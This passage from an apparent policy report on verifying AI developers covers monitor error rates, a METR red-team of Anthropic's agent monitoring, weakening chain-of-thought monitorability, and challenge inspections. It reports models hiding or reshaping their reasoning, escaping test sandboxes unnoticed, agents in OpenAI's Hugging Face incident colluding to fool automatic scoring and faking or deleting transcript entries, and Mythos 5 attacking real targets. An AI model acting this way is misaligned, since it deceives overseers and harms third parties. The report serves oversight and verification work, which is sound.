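| With a second stage that keeps 10% of false alarms | 85.5 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,170 |

The last row is included because 0.1 per cent is probably too optimistic. The second stage receives only the million conversations that looked most like violations, such as toxicology homework, crime fiction and questions from pesticide firms. A model that judges everyday traffic almost perfectly may still do badly on these, because whatever misled the first monitor can also mislead the second. The company therefore has to test the second stage on cases that the first has already flagged.

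Anthropic's two-stage monitor for the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, shows the same trade-off. The blog gu-log (2026) reports that on 10,000 real actions, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent and the full system 0.4 per cent. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than it should, the first stage missed 6.6 per cent and the full system 17 per cent. The second stage thus removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms, but also about 11 per cent of the correct ones. With only 52 cases, the full system's real miss rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 per cent. The trade-off is sensible for a tool whose false alarms interrupt programmers, but a regulator looking for rare catastrophes might prefer more false alarms and fewer misses.

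### Shared blind spots

A company can also run two monitors and investigate if either raises an alarm. Two monitors that each miss 5 per cent of violations will together miss only 0.25 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 5 per cent if they always miss the same ones.

AISI warns that models of the same family may have similar blind spots, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning of its models, presumably to keep that reasoning away from competitors. AISI said that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A verifier who can use only the inspected party's models as monitors cannot rule out that the monitor and the monitored model fail together.

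### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026 a METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring and restricting its internal agents (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to its systems and information, and its staff answered questions throughout.

Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses. Some were gaps in coverage, where the monitors did not examine certain agent activity, and Anthropic fixed one of these within a day. In other cases, the monitors examined an attack but did not reliably recognise it. METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report.

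Rein concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but that the chance of catching any particular attack was much lower. If a monitor had, say, an independent 20 per cent chance of catching each attack, it would have an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one out of ten. On average, though, eight would succeed unnoticed. Such a monitor is useful against a model that misbehaves often, but much less useful against one that needs to succeed only once.

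The reassurance came partly from the models' limitations. Rein gave them 32 ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, half good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model was right 59 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. A human researcher got about 90 per cent on a sample of 12. Rein also wrote that much of his confidence depended on the agents not knowing how the system worked. That was a fair judgement about the agents of early March, but it is a weak basis for trusting later agents, which may be more capable or may have learned about the system in training.

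The exercise was the first of its kind, and it found things that Anthropic's own staff had not. But it lasted only three weeks and covered only a subset of the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues observe that, in its published account, METR does not mention any test of whether alarms reached the right people in time. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, and some METR staff received a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May.

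### Whether monitors can still read a model's reasoning

Today's strongest models often write out their reasoning before acting, which can reveal intentions that their actions alone would not. In METR tests that Charnock and colleagues cite, access to this reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52 to 80 per cent. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, also found that reading the reasoning works better than watching actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

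Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for this to work:

- The model has to write out its reasoning, and has to need this for difficult tasks.
- People must be able to read the text.
- The text must reflect what the model actually computed.
- The monitor must recognise harmful behaviour in it.
- Reading it must reveal more than the actions do.

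In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew partly on 25 expert interviews to forecast how the conditions that monitoring depends on were likely to erode. AISI's December follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), presents results from its own tests of new models. It reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

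The first condition has weakened considerably, because models can now solve harder mathematics problems without writing down steps that a monitor could read. According to AISI figures reported by 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports a test in which OpenAI told models to change their reasoning in specified ways. For passages of about a thousand tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, against 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In March 2026 OpenAI thought such control was unlikely to pose a major risk yet, but by September it acknowledged that models of Astra's class could evade its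 reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. AISI found that models still struggle to leave out specified content when the reasoning is tens of thousands of words long.

Monitoring only a model's actions has also become less reliable. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

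Most of these results come from tests in which researchers told the model to hide something or break out. They show what models can do, but AISI gives no figure for how often models conceal their reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning, and says that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. These are good reasons not to assume that Astra is scheming, but they are less reassuring for verification, because a company or government that wanted to deceive a verifier could tell its model to hide things. Even without such an instruction, OpenAI's agents showed a milder version of the behaviour, writing noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

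Reasoning that is present and readable can still mislead a monitor. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has published the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Nobody has published an explanation either, but the reasoning may have contained plausible excuses. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. One precaution is to run one monitor on the actions alone and another on both the actions and the reasoning, and to investigate if either raises an alarm. This would have missed at most 19 per cent of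 the violations in AISI's test, but with more false alarms.

The loss of readable reasoning also makes a drop in alarms harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious alarms as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express. This could mean that Astra behaved better or that the monitor detected less. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to plan, but it sees no sign that the loss of readable reasoning will reverse by itself.

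### Why the developer's own monitoring is a declaration

If M's developer tells a regulator that its monitors cover 99.9 per cent of traffic and have found nothing serious, that is a declaration, even if an honest one, because the developer chose the monitor, decided what counts as traffic, kept the logs and wrote the summary. OpenAI reports about the same coverage for its internal coding agents. But Charnock and colleagues point out that its reasoning monitors were not running on the security tests during which its models broke into Hugging Face. The coverage figure could therefore be accurate and still leave out the activity that mattered most.

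Outsiders first need surviving, unaltered logs to turn such a declaration into evidence. Logs can be incomplete by accident. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of technical resets and runs that ended early. A company could send a verifier hashes of its logs as it writes them, so that any later change would be detectable. The proposed network taps would do much the same for data-centre traffic.

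Outsiders also need tested detection rates. The natural method is to plant known violations in the traffic and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches all of 100, its miss rate for violations like those is probably below 3 per cent. AISI did something similar with a monitor that looks for cheating in AISI's own evaluations. It ran the monitor on examples that people had identified by hand, estimated how many the monitor missed, and now treats the monitor's counts of cheating as minimums.

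The qualification "like those" matters because a monitor's detection rate depends on the violations used to test it. When Anthropic tested its training monitors on known tricks that models use to get undeserved high scores, the monitors reliably detected about 90 per cent. When a model could repeatedly rewrite its tricks while seeing the monitor's reasoning, about 40 per cent fell below the threshold for a serious alarm. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, but a verifier who suspects deliberate deception might disagree. Such a verifier should therefore choose the planted violations itself and keep them secret from the company.

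Like re-running logged requests, sampling by outsiders is a poor way to find rare violations. An inspector who read a million unflagged conversations would have only a 1.4 per cent chance of finding any of the 14 or so violations that the two-stage chain missed. But sampling works well for checking how the company handled its alarms. If 5 per cent of the dismissed alarms were wrongly dismissed, a random sample of 60 of them would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake.

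The last requirement is a duty to report, because a company that can choose what to publish can stop publishing when the results get worse. Some duties exist. California requires large developers to send its emergency services office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Illinois requires an independent audit of large developers each year. Under the EU's code of practice, developers report monitorability in a filing to the EU's AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

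None of this works unless the numbers that companies report are comparable. Davies and Bearman compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about their models' reasoning, looking for one indicator for each of their five conditions. At least one company had reported each indicator, but none had reported all five. The companies mostly used private tests and settings, so outsiders could not repeat the measurements. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw reasoning, because the other indicators cannot be checked without it. They also suggest that evaluators working inside the companies repeat the comparison. Even this may not be enough between rival states. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rely on chip monitoring, interviews and whistleblowers.

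### Privacy and data that nobody keeps

Monitoring conversations means reading what people write to an AI system about their health, work and private lives. Some business customers insist that the developer keep none of their data, so the developer has no logs of their conversations to sample or to recheck when a new kind of attack is discovered.

Developers can make monitoring less intrusive by having an automatic classifier check conversations as they happen and store nothing unless it raises an alarm. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents processes the full conversation, but people see only the interactions that appear problematic. Such limits protect most users quite well, but cases the monitor misses leave no record, so a verifier would have to rely almost entirely on planted violations.

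Data from users who consent to its use is also a poor basis for estimating misuse, because someone planning a crime has little reason to opt in. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that the company's mid-2026 comparison of its automatic monitor with approval by human users drew sessions only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. This restriction respects users' wishes, and the resulting data is a reasonable basis for improving a product.

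### Harm spread across many accounts

Some violations do not show up in any single conversation. OpenAI found that an internal agent had split a forbidden task into small steps, none of which looked obviously wrong. The pattern was detectable because the monitor covered the whole session. If a person spreads the steps across twenty accounts, or across three companies' models, no single record contains the pattern.

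A company can look for groups of accounts that share payment details, network addresses or unusual phrasing. Suppose one ordinary conversation in 1,000 touches on a certain laboratory technique, which is far too many to investigate. If 40 of 200 linked accounts ask about it, when 0.2 would be expected by chance, the company has a strong lead. Finding such groups requires the company to keep data and link people's accounts, which conflicts directly with the privacy measures above. One compromise is to keep only a coded record of the topic and the account for a limited time. No company can detect on its own a plan split across competing companies' services, so the companies would have to share leads with each other or with a government body.

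### Models that anyone can download

If the company published M's weights, anyone with suitable hardware could run M privately, and the company would receive no logs. Users could also remove M's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, undermined a model's safety training. The paper also cites an AISI finding that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes are enough.

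Gomes nevertheless argues against simply restricting downloadable models. The experiment also worked on a closed model, because its developer let customers train it further. Restrictions may also push users towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and informal channels that nobody monitors, and many countries without large data centres depend on downloadable models. Gomes thinks restrictions would drive away fewer users if they came with subsidised access to monitored cloud services. However, Gomes would rather let weights circulate widely and build checks into the chips that run them.

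Subsidised cloud access could suit a hospital or ministry that would use a monitored service if it could afford one. It does little about people who want to avoid monitoring, as Gomes accepts. Checks built into new chips would not cover the hardware people already own, and smaller models run on ordinary computers. Companies that host downloadable models can still monitor their customers, but for private copies the main evidence would be reports from victims after the harm. An evaluator testing M before it is released for download should therefore assume that users will remove its safeguards and that no one will monitor their use.

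## Challenge inspections, from chemical weapons to AI developers

Tests and monitoring of M cannot reveal that its developer is secretly running a stronger model, N, in an undeclared building. If a former employee tells the verifier where the building is, inspectors need to get inside before the company can empty it. Some arms control treaties provide for this through challenge inspections.

### How a challenge inspection differs from other visits

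A challenge inspection differs from other inspections in who can trigger it, on what grounds and with how much notice, and in what a refusal means. The best-known version is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member state that suspects a violation demand an inspection of any place in another member state. Inspectors can arrive within a day or so, and the accused state has no right to refuse them.

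| Visit | Who triggers it | Grounds | Notice | If the inspected party refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection (chemical weapons) | Any member state | Suspicion of a violation | At least 12 hours | The refusal breaks the treaty |
| Special inspection (IAEA) | The agency | Too little information to reach a conclusion | Settled in consultation with the state | The Board can insist, then report the state to the Security Council |
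| Random unannounced visit | The verifier | None needed | Little or none | The refusal breaks the agreement |
| Investigation after an incident | Usually the organisation where it happened | A known event | Agreed with the investigators | Usually there is no investigation |

A random visit is easy to carry out because it involves no accusation, but the verifier can choose only among places it already knows about. A special inspection can reach other places if the agency is willing to ask and the state agrees. The agency was not willing to ask in Syria, and North Korea did not agree. A challenge inspection lets a suspicious government act on its own intelligence without first persuading the agency that its suspicion is right.

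Two rivals can also grant each other such rights directly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that the START I treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to inspect each other's suspect activities at short notice, in addition to carrying out routine inspections.

### From request to report

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. A government with doubts about another member can first ask for an explanation, either directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council, on which 41 states sit. If 60 days pass without resolving the doubt, it can ask for a special session of all the members. It can also skip these steps and request a challenge inspection straight away:

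1. The requesting state writes to the OPCW's director-general and the Executive Council. It identifies the site, the rule it thinks the other state has broken, and the information behind its suspicion.
2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. This takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of the 41, who must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Convention. The accuser and the accused cannot vote. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.
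3. The director-general notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border.
4. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
5. The two sides negotiate the boundary of the inspection area and what the inspectors may see. The state must let them inside the boundary they asked for within 108 hours of their arrival.
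6. The team has up to 84 hours to inspect, unless the state agrees to more.
7. The inspectors deliver a final report within 30 days of finishing. The Council then considers whether a violation occurred and whether the accuser abused its right. An abusive accuser may have to bear the cost.

During the fifth and sixth steps, the accused state can use managed access, much as under the IAEA's Additional Protocol. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit chemical analysis to showing whether banned substances are present. It can also let the inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random instead of opening them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way.

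Up to 120 hours, or five days, can pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry. A state can move a lot of equipment in that time, but the inspection still has value because it is hard to remove every trace of a chemical from pipes, drains and soil.

### Why nobody has ever requested one

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* said the right had still not been used. There has been plenty of suspicion in that time, but the OPCW has used other arrangements for its special missions concerning toxic chemicals as weapons, which have taken place in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

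One explanation is that a request formally accuses another government of breaking a treaty, and the accused and its friends can retaliate. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University) argues that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a great power as its patron. The patron could hardly stop an inspection, which can proceed if just eleven Council members decline to vote against it. It must therefore protect the violator in other ways, such as threatening the accuser or preventing any penalty afterwards.

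Governments may also fear that inspectors will find nothing, either because the accusation was wrong or because the accused state used its five days to clean up. The accuser would then look dishonest or badly informed, and the accused would have a favourable report to show the world. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site.

The absence of requests could also mean that the right deters violations without anyone having to use it, but the other explanations fit equally well. Syria is a more informative case. It used chemical weapons while a member of the Convention, so the right to challenge inspections did not deter it, and governments with strong suspicions still did not request one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018, instead of launching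 airstrikes a week after a chemical attack in Douma.

The political consequences of accusing another government explain the whole record better than deterrence does, although deterrence may well have worked on other states. Governments repeatedly sent OPCW investigators to look into suspected chemical weapons use, and each time they chose a less accusatory way to do it than a challenge inspection. For AI, too, a strong right of inspection can be of little use if invoking it requires one government to accuse another.

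Because no challenge inspection has ever taken place, practical arrangements have also lapsed. As of May 2025, 51 member states had not said where inspectors should enter the country, 107 had given no information about which radio frequencies inspectors could use, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. Inspectors normally leave after at most seven years, so the organisation keeps losing people who have trained for challenge inspections.

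### What inspectors would examine at an AI company

Inspectors would probably begin with the chips. They could count them, compare serial numbers with sales records, and check the building's electricity use. These checks would show how much computation was possible but not what the chips were used for.

Inspectors could next examine checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. A checkpoint that matches no declared model is strong evidence of an undeclared one. Inspectors could also run it through the same tests as M to find out whether N is stronger.

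Logs connect the chips to the checkpoints. They show who started a training run, how long it lasted and which data it used, and who has queried the finished model. They also help inspectors check innocent explanations, for example that the unknown checkpoint is a failed early version of M.

Staff can explain what the files mean and say what is missing from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview people at a site, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes the same for AI researchers, perhaps with their own government overseeing the interview. It also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way. A company hiding such work would then need several people to lie, and any of them might later talk to an inspector.

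The Convention's version of managed access would need changes to work at AI companies. A chemical plant can log off its computers to protect unrelated secrets, but an AI company's computers hold most of the evidence. Inspectors would need some way to search them without reading everything, such as software that reports only whether a file matches a declared model.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

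The closest thing to such an inspection so far followed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026. During a hacking test, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

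OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.

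Wijk and colleagues concluded from the investigation that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder had earlier reported that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted route, though OpenAI had not intended this.

The investigators also checked whether their evidence was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out the limitations of this selection, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. They took 100 random messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This was a good test because it used one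 source of evidence to look for gaps in another, as IAEA analysts do.

The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. They could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used similar message boards in training since May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreed scope also excluded whether OpenAI's protective measures had worked and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

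Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an assistant failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the assistants were lying but could not rule it out. An inspector facing a hostile company would need a different model for this work, or far more time.

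### AISI investigates itself

AISI's own incident began in the same month. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour they had stopped every run of the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, and the project's maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

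The misconduct had started three days before the alarm. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, so it relied on general network security to detect problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs with unsanctioned actions among Mythos 5's 43. Adding the one GPT-5.6 Sol run gives the same total as AISI's.

AISI then replayed the incident to find out why it happened. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before the attack, added evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

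These results are strong evidence against the most innocent explanation, that the model lacked information about its target. In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, while three other models did so 0 to 13 per cent of the time (Kumari 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The misconduct therefore depended heavily on the model, not just on a badly designed test. Replays are not informative for every model, though. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays because that model suspected a simulation too often for the results to mean much.

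The two organisations shared their findings and protected sensitive material by letting only a few researchers on each side read the unredacted transcripts. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

Neither investigation was a challenge inspection. OpenAI invited its investigators, and AISI investigated itself. Everyone already knew something had gone wrong, and no outsider could have insisted on entry if OpenAI or AISI had refused. This dependence on goodwill can affect what investigators write. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their work might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing future invitations.

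Charnock and colleagues discuss an arrangement closer to a challenge inspection, in which evaluators who already have access to a company can make unannounced visits at their own discretion. They also recommend that companies and evaluators agree on access, security and legal protections before an incident occurs. METR and OpenAI settled the terms of their investigation only on 29 July, 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

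### Keeping the evidence until inspectors arrive

Digital evidence is easier to destroy than chemical or nuclear traces. A company that receives 12 hours' notice can delete a model and overwrite the disks, leaving nothing like the particles that IAEA inspectors collect on cotton cloth. The Convention's five-day delay would make most AI inspections pointless unless the company had to preserve its records beforehand.

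Honest companies lose evidence too. Technical resets left gaps in OpenAI's transcripts, and agents in the Hugging Face incident also interfered with theirs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked small parts of their own transcripts in roughly 7 per cent of those examined. Other agents tried to delete earlier entries. The investigators found no case where this succeeded, but they could not rule it out. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on a system that ran the message board, which OpenAI copied on 20 July. The models under investigation may therefore have been able to alter the evidence.

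Replays also depend on whether the transcript and the model are still available. AISI could test explanations for Mythos 5's behaviour because it had both. The investigators at OpenAI had transcripts but could not run the main model, so they could not repeat its decisions under changed conditions.

A preservation rule would therefore have to cover checkpoints as well as logs, and apply before anyone suspects anything. The company could store both for a fixed period and send hashes of both to the verifier. At one terabyte each, a hundred checkpoints would fit on four large hard drives, so lack of storage would be a weak reason for not keeping them. When an inspection begins, the company would have to stop all deletion, including automatic clean-ups. This would serve the same purpose as recording the vehicles that leave a chemical site.

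Because hashes cannot restore a deleted file, the rules could treat an unexplained gap in the records as a violation in itself. Otherwise a company with something serious to hide would be better off deleting the file and apologising than handing it over.

None of this helps with a model whose files the company never reported. For such a model, inspectors would depend more on former employees and on records the company doesn't control, such as the electricity supplier's bills and the chip seller's invoices.

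### How strong a signal has to be

Possible signals include a tip from an employee, an unexplained rise in a building's electricity use, missing chips, or a product that improves faster than the company's declared training could explain. Tips matter most for violations that leave few physical traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests paying for them, as the US financial regulator does. The regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010.

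Suppose that 5 per cent of data centres like the suspected one hide a violation. A certain pattern of electricity use appears in 90 per cent of violations and 10 per cent of innocent cases. If the verifier sees the pattern, then

*P*(violation | signal) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 32%.

The signal raises the probability of a violation about sixfold, to 0.32. That is too low to justify a penalty but may be high enough to justify an inspection. If catching a violation has value *V* and inspecting an innocent company does harm *C*, an inspection that would reliably find a violation is worthwhile when 0.32 × *V* exceeds 0.68 × *C*, so *V* must be at least about twice *C*. *V* is surely that large for a secret model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A written request for an explanation would be enough for a late report about a loosened filter.

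The starting figure matters as much as the signal. If only 1 per cent of such data centres hide violations, the same pattern raises the chance to about 8 per cent. With the original starting figure, a second, independent signal of the same strength would raise the chance from 32 per cent to about 81 per cent. An employee who became suspicious because of the electricity bill would not count as an independent source.

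By the same arithmetic, if inspectors would find a real violation 80 per cent of the time, a visit that finds nothing lowers the chance of a violation from 32 to about 9 per cent. This is still above the initial 5 per cent. Getting back to 5 per cent would require a detection probability of about 89 per cent. An innocent company therefore has its own reason to want inspectors to see a lot.

### Inspections in the draft superintelligence agreement

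Scher and colleagues would use challenge inspections mainly to find hidden chips. Their draft agreement, for a coalition led by the United States and China, bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to those facilities. Elsewhere, governments would combine challenge inspections with intelligence, chip sales records, electricity monitoring and whistleblowers. The coalition could enforce the rules with sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, by disrupting a forbidden project.

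These limits suggest what inspectors would have to find. If H100s run at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 16 would take about five years to reach the banned threshold, but 1,000 would take about a month. A thousand chips fill only a few dozen cabinets, so inspectors might have a few weeks to identify and enter a building that could look ordinary from outside.

The agreement also restricts research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes using international search warrants to verify those restrictions. A warrant could cover buildings, files and computers. An international judge would approve it, and the host country would have consented to that judge's appointment. This is meant to prevent countries from policing themselves too leniently and foreign authorities from overreaching.

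Challenge inspections would be difficult under the draft agreement because its Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, which also have the most advanced AI to hide. The chemical weapons procedure protects a request for inspection by making it hard to assemble a majority against it and by excluding the accuser and the accused from the vote. If one of two council members accuses the other, nobody is left to vote. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting each country's own efforts to check on the other, which helps the two powers more than smaller states with weaker intelligence services.

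Small experiments are another gap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Such work fits within the 16-chip allowance, so inspectors could find a legal set of chips and miss the illegal research done on it. To detect that research, they would have to search notes and code and question people, which intrudes much further into private life than counting chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement could leak sensitive information and create openings for authoritarian abuse, but they consider the danger from superintelligence greater.

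### Inspections that no government has to request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an unusual pattern in the use of compute should automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government would have to accuse another or reveal its intelligence. An AI treaty organisation would look for such patterns in data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services. An inspection would carry less stigma because everyone would know that a formula had prompted it. The proposal came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and leaves open how sensitive the triggers should be.

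That choice determines how many innocent operators are inspected. If the organisation monitored 1,000 data centres and the earlier figures applied, it would make 140 visits and find violations at no more than 45 of them. That number of visits is manageable, given that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. But at least 95 innocent operators would have to admit inspectors, and their governments might soon demand a less sensitive trigger.

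If the trigger formula is public, a company could also avoid inspection by spreading its computing over several sites and keeping each one below the limit. If the formula is secret, governments have to accept inspections under a rule they cannot examine, and will suspect that it was designed to target them. Much of the data would come from the state under suspicion, and a hidden data centre with its own generators might not appear in the grid data. Automatic triggers would therefore work better as an addition to governments' right to request inspections than as a replacement for it.

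The organisation could avoid some unnecessary visits by first asking the operator for an explanation, which might be as simple as a new cooling system. But asking would also warn a guilty operator, so the duty to stop deleting records would have to begin when the operator receives the question.

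## What verifiers need to see, and who can compel it

The investigators who went into OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident saw what OpenAI agreed to show them. They could explain much of the agents' behaviour, but the agreed scope kept them from judging whether OpenAI's protective measures had worked. Other outside evaluators' conclusions similarly depend on what a company lets them see, unless someone can compel it to show more.

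### Matching access to the question

An evaluator can answer some questions about M with only a customer's account. For example, anyone can ask the public version how to make a nerve agent and see whether it refuses. To find out whether M is able to explain it, an evaluator needs a version without the refusals and filters, which developers call a "helpful-only" model. If the evaluator suspects that M is hiding an ability, they need white-box access so that they can retrain M or examine its internal states. Even white-box access would not reveal whether the company has a second model or whether anybody reads the monitor's alarms.

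| Access | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the product refuses a request, and whether a particular bypass works | What M could do without its filters |
| M with protective measures removed | Whether M can do a task with the testers' prompts and tools | Whether M is hiding an ability or suspects a test |
| White-box access to M | Whether retraining brings out more ability, and whether M behaves differently when testers suppress its suspicion | Whether customers get this model, and what else the company runs |
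| Staff, documents and live systems | Which models the staff know about, who uses them, and what happens to alarms | Whether the company is hiding something from these staff and evaluators |

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, turn the model-testing part of this into three access levels. Each combines a depth of access to the model with an amount of information about it:

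- **AL1:** black-box access and minimal information. This might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- **AL2:** grey-box access, which shows some of the model's internals, and substantial information. It might suit a release with a significant jump in ability.
- **AL3:** white-box access and comprehensive information, for a model far beyond its predecessors or a release decision that depends on the results.

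The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues believe their access levels match the code's three standards of appropriateness, which are best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

Removing M's filters doesn't by itself take an evaluator beyond black-box access, because they still see only the outputs. Grey-box access can make a big difference even without the weights. Suppose M gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If the interface also shows the probability M gives to each possible next word, the evaluator can feed in the dangerous answer and calculate its probability in a single pass. (They do need to know what answer to look for, and M may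 have thousands of ways to phrase it.)

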